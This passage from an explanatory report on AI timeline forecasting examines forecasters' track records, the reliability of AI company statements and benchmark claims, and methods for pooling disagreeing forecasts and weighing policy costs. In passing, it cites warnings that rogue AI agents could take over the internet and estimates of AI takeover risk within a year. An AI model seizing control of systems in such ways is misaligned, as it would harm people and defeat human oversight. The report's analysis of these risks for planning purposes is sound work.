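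The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Most use METR's estimate for one company or that company's data about itself, so an error there would affect several of them. The authors published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain mistakes. They also want a pause in AI development, which is a reasonable conclusion from their forecast but could make them less inclined to doubt it.

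Their forecasts have moved both ways. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put it at mid-2028 by April, and in August it moved only slightly earlier. The forecasters now expect AI to replace researchers as well as engineers in 2027. Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, but a government that had planned a slow program around the January date would have found by November that it had about two years less than planned.

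Other forecasters had thought a large acceleration unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that the next few years would bring six years of progress in two, a tripling of the pace. The median AI forecasting expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Forecasters raised their estimates to 18% when they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects. METR's estimate for Anthropic is below a tripling but close enough to make 8% look low. Some people revised their views after METR's report and others did not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel among those who now expect superintelligence by 2030, alongside many continuing skeptics.

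### Forecasts that have come due

None of the long-range dates can be checked yet, but these organizations have also asked many short-range questions. They wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers, so the results are better evidence of accuracy than famous stories about experts who were right or wrong.

In 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The first accuracy results appeared in September 2025. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both groups had underestimated progress on three standard AI tests, which covered competition mathematics, academic knowledge and the understanding of long passages. The experts had given the actual result on each test a 21% to 44% chance, and the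 superforecasters 7% to 20%. AI also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

LEAP's panelists knew about this rapid progress but still underestimated what would follow. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so solving two more would raise a score from 20% to 33%, but larger tests show the same pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his own forecasts as a panelist. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was higher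 than most panelists' forecasts. By September, AI had scored 94%.

The panel's most striking miss was in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covered the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Fourteen months after the survey closed in September 2025, a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was found with AI. Todd also counts OpenAI's September 2026 solution to another of the problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

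AI researchers had expected to wait much longer. In the 2023 survey they put such a result 27 years away, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 with more than 1,000 researchers, and Todd reports that the median date was then about 2054. That was four years later than the 2023 estimate, but the result came less than two years after the December 2024 survey.

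As with Fermi's 10% estimate for a chain reaction, one surprise does not prove that the panel was careless, but it is a reason to trust some forecasters more than others. Suppose one forecaster had given the proof a 10% chance and another 50%. The proof was five times as likely on the second forecaster's view, so it should raise our trust in the second relative to the first by a factor of five. We can't simply multiply such factors across all the mathematics and programming results, because the results are not independent. If AI progress in general is faster than forecasters expected, they will be wrong about many tests together, and ten misses may be closer to one large error than to ten separate ones.

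The LEAP panel's forecast can also be compared with METR's measurements of AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to AI models, and estimates how the models' chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR usually quotes horizons for a 50% success rate, but LEAP asked about 80%, for which the horizons are much shorter. Comparing the panel's forecast with METR's headline figures would therefore make the panel look less accurate than it was.

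| Longest 80% time horizon | Hours |
|---|---|
| When the survey opened, April 20, 2026 | 1.5 |
| METR's result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, May 8, 2026 | 3.1 |
| Public's median forecast for the end of 2026 | 3.0 |
| Experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 | 3.4 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2026 | 3.5 |

Within 18 days, the horizon had grown by most of the amount the experts expected over eight months. In October, Todd thought his forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track.

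The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. In April, Kokotajlo estimated that horizons double about every four months, down from an earlier estimate of 5.5 months. The horizon was 3.1 hours in May, so it needs about 1.4 doublings to reach eight hours. It would reach that length in late October 2026 if each doubling takes four months, or in late December if each takes 5.5. These dates are extrapolations, and growth could slow, but it would have to slow very sharply for 2030 to be right.

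People who expected rapid progress did better on near-term abilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to surpass humans by 2030. Their median forecasts of 2025 results on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same group underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

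*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that by early 2026 measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and Todd cites a range of 70% to 90%. But revenue had overtaken the scenario, in which the largest AI company earned at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

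Forecasts about the wider economy have held up better than forecasts about AI models. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there has been none. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. A government that uses the panel's record to correct its forecasts should therefore move forecast dates earlier for AI abilities, but not automatically for unemployment.

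In late 2025, superforecasters usually expected less progress than the experts where the two groups disagreed. By May 2026, they expected AGI and an eight-hour time horizon slightly earlier than the experts did. The criticism that superforecasters are slow to take AI seriously is based on their earlier answers. But their skill was measured mainly on short-term political and economic questions, and they did worse than the experts on AI between 2022 and 2025.

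### Forecasts that came too early

The recent forecasts that proved wrong were mostly too cautious, but many older ones predicted progress too early. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

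These mistakes are famous, so they are a poor sample of forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also uses a poor sample, because the site collects the "loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than average. It counted one success among the first five predictions it settled, and three of the four failures came from leaders of AI companies.

A fairer test is the list of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that judges rated fewer than half of the predictions as having come true in time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Chips had become cheaper at a steady rate for decades, so people who projected that trend usually got the timing roughly right. This gives some support to forecasts built on trends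 in computing, but Simon correctly predicted much faster computers and still misjudged what speed alone would let them do.

AI researchers have sometimes thought their earlier forecasts were too optimistic. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues had asked about in 2016. The survey dates partly support the old joke that human-level AI is always a few decades away.

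| Survey | Even-chance date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 2040–2050 | About 27 to 38 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |

The first row comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). These surveys put different questions to different people, so small changes between rows mean little. But the forecast date came 21 years closer in the seven years from 2016 to 2023, whereas a permanently receding goal would get no closer. The last two rows do fit the pattern of a receding goal, though a repeat survey of the same panel could change that.

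The panel's errors on mathematics and programming don't justify shifting its 2050 date by the same proportion. Computers can often check answers in both subjects, so models can practice on huge numbers of problems. The panel's definition of AGI also covers nurses' paperwork, sales negotiations and managing people, where nobody can check the answers as quickly. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 without bringing office automation any closer. However, Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas today's models learned mathematics, programming and conversation with largely the same methods. AI research is also partly programming, so faster progress in programming could speed up everything else.

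The record therefore gives good reason to think that the median LEAP expert's forecast is too late, but much weaker reason to pick a particular earlier date. It gives no support to 2116, a date that is so late at least partly because of how the question was asked.

The next two years will provide evidence about which of the forecasters who disagree most is right, though less than they may hope. Ege Erdil told Patel that he expects AI in 2027 to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. If we take the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 to be 20% for Erdil and exactly 50% for Kokotajlo, the arrival of such AIs by then would favor Kokotajlo's judgment by a factor of 2.5. Their absence would favor Erdil's by a factor of only 1.6, because Erdil would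 have given that outcome an 80% chance and Kokotajlo 50%.

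## How far to trust what AI companies say about timelines

AI companies see much of the evidence about AI progress months before anyone else, but how people interpret that evidence affects the money and staff they can attract and the laws they face. A government that ignores them loses its best-informed sources, but simply believing them would repeat the mistake of the senators who took their missile estimates from the Air Force.

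### What people inside the companies know

AI company staff can test a model long before the public hears of it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found the new attack on lattice problems. Outside forecasters had no way to know this a month earlier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models.

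Employees also see how much of the research AI does. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could hardly produce a sensible line of code four years earlier and now does most of the programming at the leading AI companies. But the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster research goes. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI does all of it instantly, the research goes at most twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Sarma and colleagues want companies to track these effects in a standard way, but expect them to hesitate to share the figures for fear of competitors and regulators.

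AI companies' inside knowledge is most useful for the near future. An unreleased model is a rough guide to what the public will have in several months, but a much weaker guide to 2035. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind doesn't expect full automation until around 2040, while Amodei has repeatedly named 2026 or 2027 for something similar. Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organization, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

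### What may bend their statements

Predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps a company raise money, because investors will pay more for a share of something that may soon do most human work. The investment can then look like independent evidence that the prediction is right. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms spending the most are often the ones making the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts reinforce each other. A firm may also spend heavily on a prospect it considers unlikely, because falling behind a competitor that succeeded would be disastrous. Fear of a German atomic bomb motivated the American bomb project in the same way.

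Warnings can also help a company hire. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, so that those companies copy the practices. This may well make the industry safer, but a reputation for caution also brings Anthropic talented staff.

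Company leaders may also want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, or they may simply be frightened. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, well before Anthropic existed, so the company's interests cannot fully explain his concern. One person can have several of these motives, and outsiders can rarely tell them apart.

### Von der Leyen's sentence about human reasoning

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, discussed the European Union's next long-term budget on May 20, 2025, in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*. She recalled that when governments negotiated the current budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said.

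She had been more careful in Paris in February, when she said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* that "some expect" such models within a year. That month Amodei wrote that AI systems would resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. By May she had replaced "some" with "we" and left out Amodei's "possibly", much as the advisers' range of 2% to 20% never reached President Ford.

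The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) used freedom of information rules to ask the Commission for its evidence. Combs (2025) reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that, after a lengthy process, the Commission pointed to statements by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

On November 10, 2025, the ICCL published an open letter from 73 scientists asking her to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A Czech blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), reproduces the letter's opening. The signers called her claim "unscientific and inaccurate" and the executives' words "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* reports that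 they argued no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning and wanted the Commission to get independent scientific advice.

A Commission spokesperson denied that the Commission was forecasting human-level AI for 2026. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the spokesperson said the point was only that AI had advanced faster than "older forecasts" implied. On this view, responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios.

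That is a sensible policy, but it is not what von der Leyen had said in May. Her comparison with 2050 also made progress look faster than it was, because the two dates were for different goals. Surveys from before the budget talks had given dates around 2050 for machines that match or beat people at almost everything, which is much harder than "approaching human reasoning".

In fairness to the Commission, she was arguing for more room in the budget to respond to surprises, and that case would have been just as good if AI had been decades from human reasoning. She said that 90% of the current budget had been committed from the start and that flexible funds came to less than 4%. She also mentioned floods, storms and heatwaves.

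Two of the critics, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), thought more was at stake. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, they wrote that more than 200 people had signed the letter. They found similar language in the Commission's plan for AI investment, which expects the next models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also listed costs, including about €7 million over three years for the Commission's own chatbot project and a plan to triple Europe's data center capacity within five to seven years. These costs are real, but an office chatbot needs only today's AI, and data centers have many other uses. Shrishak and Birhane do not show that the Commission would have spent less if it had expected AGI in 2050.

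The ICCL later complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had used ChatGPT to generate at least one link in a reply to a request for documents. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, the Commission answered that staff follow guidelines and that there is always human oversight.

### Weak evidence for a forecast that came close

By late 2026 AI had scored 94% on the mathematics test FrontierMath, and it reasoned better than almost everyone on problems with checkable answers. It was less reliable on work without clear answers, and Erdil's forecast that AI will be able to beat any video game in 2027 implies that it could not yet do so. Nobody had defined "human reasoning" in advance, so someone using a strict definition could still judge von der Leyen's claim wrong. In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby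 Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which hikers can see clearly from below but struggle to find the edge of once they reach it. Ord thinks it is already debatable whether AGI has arrived.

On an ordinary reading of "approach", though, the scientists were mostly wrong to call the claim inaccurate. But they were right that the Commission had relied on three executives who profit from excitement about AI, and had apparently not checked their statements against independent evidence.

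A forecast can turn out right even when the method behind it is poor. The Air Force correctly predicted an early Soviet bomb, but its early dates for Soviet missiles proved wrong. An official who repeats an interested party's forecasts will likewise be right when that party happens to be right. In May 2025 the Commission could have found independent support for a shorter timeline, including METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI could complete, and added that most surveyed researchers expected a much longer one.

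In June 2026, the Commission announced a panel of 60 independent experts to advise it on general-purpose AI and its risks (Agence Europe, *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*, 2026). The EU's AI Act already required such a panel, so it was not a concession to the letter.

### What company leaders predicted

The table below includes only predictions specific enough to put a date on. Ord's essay quotes Amodei's predictions from January and February 2025, and Sarma and colleagues quote Anthropic's advice to the White House that March. Amodei's prediction about code comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Altman's predictions are from his essays *The Intelligence Age* (2024), *Reflections* (2025) and *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), and from a public post in October 2025. Shane Legg, a co-founder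 of DeepMind, published his on his blog, and Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, gave his to reporters.

| Date | Who | Wording | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | Legg | Human-level AGI: "a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025" | Open |
| September 2024 | Altman | "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days" | Open; 3,000 days end in December 2032 |
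| January 2025 | Altman | "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and change companies' output | Agents arrived; little effect on output in 2025 |
| January 2025 | Amodei | AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" is "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" | Open until the end of 2027 |
| February 2025 | Amodei | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)" | Open |
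| March 2025 | Amodei | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code"; in twelve, perhaps "essentially all" | Too early |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Coming due now |
| March 2025 | Hassabis | "over the next five to 10 years", "we'll start to move towards" AGI | Open until 2030–2035 |
| June 2025 | Altman | "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | Right |
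| October 2025 | Altman | Goal: "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | Due, but with no agreed test |

Altman's prediction of novel insights was right, though many experts doubted it at the time. Amodei's prediction about code was roughly right for some AI companies but wrong for the software industry as a whole. In his later essay he still wrote only "most of the code", and only about the major AI companies. Company leaders seem better at predicting what AI can do than how quickly other people will use it. But few of these predictions have reached their target dates, and they were chosen because they are well known, so they aren't a fair sample.

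Many company forecasts are hard to prove wrong. Altman said it was "possible" that superintelligence would arrive in a few thousand days, which would remain true even if it never arrived. Amodei gave the same years in two statements a month apart, but called the outcome "most likely" in one and only "possibly" true in the other. Ord warns that when people hear a named year, they take it as the date from which they can complain that nothing has happened. Even Legg, who gave a probability distribution, is usually quoted as having said 2028.

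Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI for early 2027 will be the next test of company timelines. Anthropic defined powerful AI as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, among other abilities. AI has probably met that standard in mathematics, but nobody has shown that it has done so across most sciences. In January 2026 Amodei predicted Nobel-level performance in "multiple fields" within one to two years, which moved the end of the window to early 2028 and replaced the phrase "most disciplines". The forecast is best judged by its original wording.

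### When the companies asked to slow down

On September 12, 2026, leaders of four rival AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, it began with an essay by Dario Amodei, who warned that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman and Hassabis agreed the same day. On November 30, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind again called for limits within hours of one another.

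Businesses usually fight limits on what they sell, so a company that asks for limits is more believable than one that asks for subsidies. Some of the leaders also accepted business setbacks. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models and delayed the initial training of its next one by six weeks. Some employees want to stop training new models altogether, although many of them would lose money if their company fell behind.

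David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs. A $10 million assessment is trivial for a company with $65 billion in annual revenue but ruinous for one with $20 million. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he also said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

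Sacks's economics is sound, but its importance depends on which companies the rules cover. Rules that apply only to the most powerful models would spare most startups. Advocates of AI safety reply that small models can be dangerous too, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. If they are right, the rules would have to cover small models as well, which would strengthen Sacks's objection.

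Some supporters of regulation are also suspicious of the companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative *National Review*, reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside his own company.

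Whether the companies were speaking against their own interests depends on what they expected to happen otherwise. If they expected no regulation, they were offering to give something up. But Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI, and supervised development is better for the companies than a ban. Berkowitz suggests that endorsing restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

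Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, which is a fair test of their motives. A company seeking an advantage would gladly ask for a law but would be reluctant to delay its own products. Anthropic's six-week delay therefore counts slightly in its favor, but six weeks is short and outsiders can't confirm the reason for the delay. Even if the companies are seeking regulatory capture, their warnings could still be true.

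A government can learn little about dates from even a sincere warning. Paul Christiano, the new OpenAI board member who spoke to Patel as a private citizen, put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. Someone who believes that will want urgent action but still expect the year to pass without a takeover. Officials would misunderstand him if they inferred from his urgency that a takeover was probably months away.

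### Outside evaluators and their limits

An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside a company with much the same access as an employee. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR this kind of access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

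These evaluators can check the claims that outsiders most need checked, such as how well an unreleased model performs and how much AI speeds up research. But AI companies admit them voluntarily, whereas banks are required to admit examiners, so evaluators may hesitate to publish something embarrassing for fear of losing access. A delay of two or three months also matters when some forecasts have moved by a year between January and November. METR works inside both companies, so a flaw in its methods could mislead people about both. Even with full access, evaluators would still have to forecast what will happen in 2028.

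### Who paid for the test, and which model took it

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test on which earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI, which built the test, disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the test. Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI kept some problems back as a check.

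The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI's 25% figure came from a different version of the model, a somewhat different set of problems, and probably more computing power, so the gap does not show that OpenAI cheated. The later score of 94% shows that the rapid progress was real. But for four months, anyone forecasting from the 25% figure was relying on a model that the public could not use.

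Meta's Llama 4 is a clearer case of choosing the model to suit the test. In April 2025 a version of it ranked second on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released ranked about 30 places lower. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but the site's operators said Meta should have been clearer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) later reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the launch.

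Publishing only the best of many results exaggerates a model's ability even if nobody tunes anything. Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and luck moved each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score would then be about 20 points too high on average. A reader who does not know how many versions the company tried cannot correct for this.

### Reading a company's statement

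Company statements often combine a measured result, a forecast and a policy request, and the strength of one is a poor guide to the strength of the others. Amodei's 2026 statements contain all three.

| Part | Example | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Measured result | AI writes most of the code at major AI companies | Who measured it, and who paid? Which model, out of how many attempts? Can an outsider repeat it? |
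| Forecast | Rogue agents might take over the internet by March 2027 | How likely, and what exactly would count? How did this person's earlier forecasts turn out? What do people with no stake expect? |
| Policy request | Congress should require companies to slow down | Who would gain? Would it still make sense if the forecast were ten years too early? |

A company's measured results deserve the most trust once an outsider has reproduced them. Its forecasts deserve extra weight when they cover the next several months, where its private evidence helps most, and little extra weight beyond that. Its policy requests need separate justification, including an estimate of whether the measure would reduce the danger.

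In her budget speech, von der Leyen made a forecast and a policy request, but gave no measured result to support the forecast. The request did not depend on the forecast, because she could have left out the sentence about human reasoning and still made the case for a flexible budget.

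## Combining forecasts that disagree and deciding when to act

Many decisions, unlike von der Leyen's budget request, depend on how likely an event is. When experts disagree, a government can combine their forecasts into one number or look for a policy that makes sense whichever expert is right.

Ege Erdil puts the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at 50%, again rounded down.

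### Two ways to average

The simple average of 20% and 50% is 35%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this *linear pooling* and compares it with *logarithmic pooling*, which averages the logarithms of the odds. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% means odds of 0.25 and 50% means odds of 1. For two forecasters, averaging log odds amounts to multiplying their odds and taking the square root:

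√(0.25 × 1) = 0.5.

Odds of 0.5 are a chance of 1 in 3, or 33%.

The two methods nearly agree here, but they differ greatly when one forecaster is almost certain. If one person says 1 in 1,000 and another says 50%, the simple average is 25% and the log-odds average is about 3%. If any forecaster gives the event a 0% chance, the log-odds average is also zero, however many others disagree.

Averaging probabilities and averaging log odds suit different kinds of disagreement. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), averaging log odds is exactly right when both forecasters are repeating the same evidence. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the simple average, using the example of two experts who say 1% and 10%. The simple average is 5.5%, and the log-odds average is 3.2%. If one of the experts is right and nobody can tell which, 5.5% is correct. Erdil and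 Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how much AI can speed up AI research, and one of them is probably much closer to the truth, which favors the simple average.

Sometimes the combined forecast should be more extreme than any of the individual ones. Suppose two people each start by giving an event a 50% chance, and each then finds separate evidence that quadruples the odds. Both will say 80%. Someone who knew all the evidence would quadruple the odds twice, to 16 to 1, and say 94%. In forecasting tournaments, researchers have improved combined forecasts by multiplying the average log odds by a number greater than one, which they call *extremizing*. A multiplier of 1.5 would turn 33% into 26%. But this pushes every forecast away from 50%, and there is no reason to treat 50% as the neutral starting point for superintelligence by 2029. AI forecasters also share much of their evidence, which weakens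 the case for extremizing.

### Track records and shared sources

A government could give more weight to the forecaster with the better record. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known formal method for doing this. Experts give low, middle and high estimates for a set of quantities whose true values the analysts know or soon will. The analysts then score each expert on how often the true values fall inside the expert's ranges and on how narrow those ranges are, since very wide ranges are seldom wrong but provide little information. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the ranges miss the true values too often.

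Giving Kokotajlo's forecast twice the weight of Erdil's would make the average 40%, and doing the reverse would make it 30%. Even if one forecaster's track record were clearly better and justified doubling his weight, the average would therefore move only five percentage points from the equal-weight figure of 35%.

The harder problem is finding suitable questions to test forecasters on. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI test results. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself did best. A group of superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and did so again in the second year, when AI researchers' forecasts had improved. These results are useful evidence of who can predict test scores, but they reveal much less about who can predict the date of AGI.

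Forecasts that rely on the same source should not count as independent. Suppose three more people join the discussion and say 50%, because they and Kokotajlo all trust the same METR estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing. Averaging all five forecasts gives 44%. But if the four rely only on that estimate, they should count as one forecast, and the average should stay at 35%.

Statisticians have a formula for partial overlap. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is as reliable as that of

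*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may well be correlated. One economist or historian with different evidence could be worth more to a minister than fifty more AI researchers.

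### Why averaging dates hides early risk

Reports often combine forecasts by averaging years, which can hide the chance that an event will happen much sooner. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that it will happen by the end of 2028, which makes 2028 the median date. Another gives a 20% chance by then and has a median of 2040. The average of the medians is 2034, so a government might think it has eight years to prepare, even though the average chance that the event will happen by the end of 2028 is 35%.

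Even one person's median can mislead. In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord describes a forecast that Kokotajlo had published by early 2026 for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. The median was 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Kokotajlo has since moved these dates earlier. Anyone who heard only "2030" would have missed the chance of a much earlier or much later arrival. A planner should therefore ask how likely the event is before a particular deadline, such as the date when a protective measure will be ready.

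### The chance at which a measure pays for itself

Suppose that a measure costs *C*, whether or not the event happens, and that it would avert a loss of *A* if the event did happen. If the chance of the event is *p*, the measure averts *p* × *A* on average. It is worth its cost if

*p* × *A* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *A*.

Action is justified when the probability of the forecast event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avert. The earlier calculations for the atomic bomb and the swine flu vaccine had the same form.

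Suppose preparing for superintelligence would avert a loss of 50 units. If preparation costs 2, it is worthwhile when the probability of superintelligence is above 2/50, or 4%. Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are both far above that threshold, so the government should prepare and doesn't need to decide between them. If preparation costs 15, the threshold is 30%, which lies between the two forecasts. Under Erdil's, preparation averts an expected loss of 10, for a net loss of 5. Under Kokotajlo's, it averts an expected loss of 25, for a net gain of 10.

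Only the costly measure requires combining the forecasts. At 35%, it averts an expected loss of 17.5, for a net gain of 2.5, and at 33% there is still a slight net gain. These margins are too small to give much confidence. In the conversation with Patel, Erdil gave a range of 10% to 20%, and using 10% would lower the simple average to 30%, exactly the threshold.

The estimate of *A* deserves at least as much scrutiny as the forecast. If the 15-unit measure averted 100 units, the threshold would be 15% and both men should support it. If it averted 25, the threshold would be 60% and neither should support it on these figures. A government that improves its estimate of *p* without checking whether the measure would work could still choose badly.

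### Choosing the smallest possible regret

Some decision-makers would rather not use a probability when experts disagree this much. They can instead compare actions by *regret*, the difference between an action's result and the result of the action that would have been best given what happened.

If the government takes the 15-unit measure and the event doesn't happen, its regret is the 15 it could have saved. If it does nothing and the event happens, it loses 50 when it could have spent 15, so its regret is 35.

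| | No event | Event happens | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the measure | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 35 | 35 |

A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should take the measure, even though the measure costs more than it saves in the earlier calculation for Erdil's 20%. People who say it is better to be safe than sorry are often reasoning this way.

In a two-way choice like this, the rule gives the same answer as assuming a 50% chance, although it appears to avoid probabilities. It recommends any measure that costs less than half the loss it would avert. If every expert agreed that the chance was 1 in 1,000, the rule would still recommend spending 15 to avert an average loss of 0.05.

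The rule's recommendation can also change when the government adds an option that nobody should take. Suppose the government could also make a huge investment that earns 25 if there is no event but loses 100 if there is one. The largest regret from this gamble is 85, so the rule rejects it. But if there is no event, the profit the government could have made from the gamble raises the regret from taking the measure to 40 and the regret from doing nothing to 25. The largest regrets are now 40 for taking the measure and 35 for doing nothing, so the rule recommends doing nothing. A lobbyist could therefore get that result just by proposing a reckless investment.

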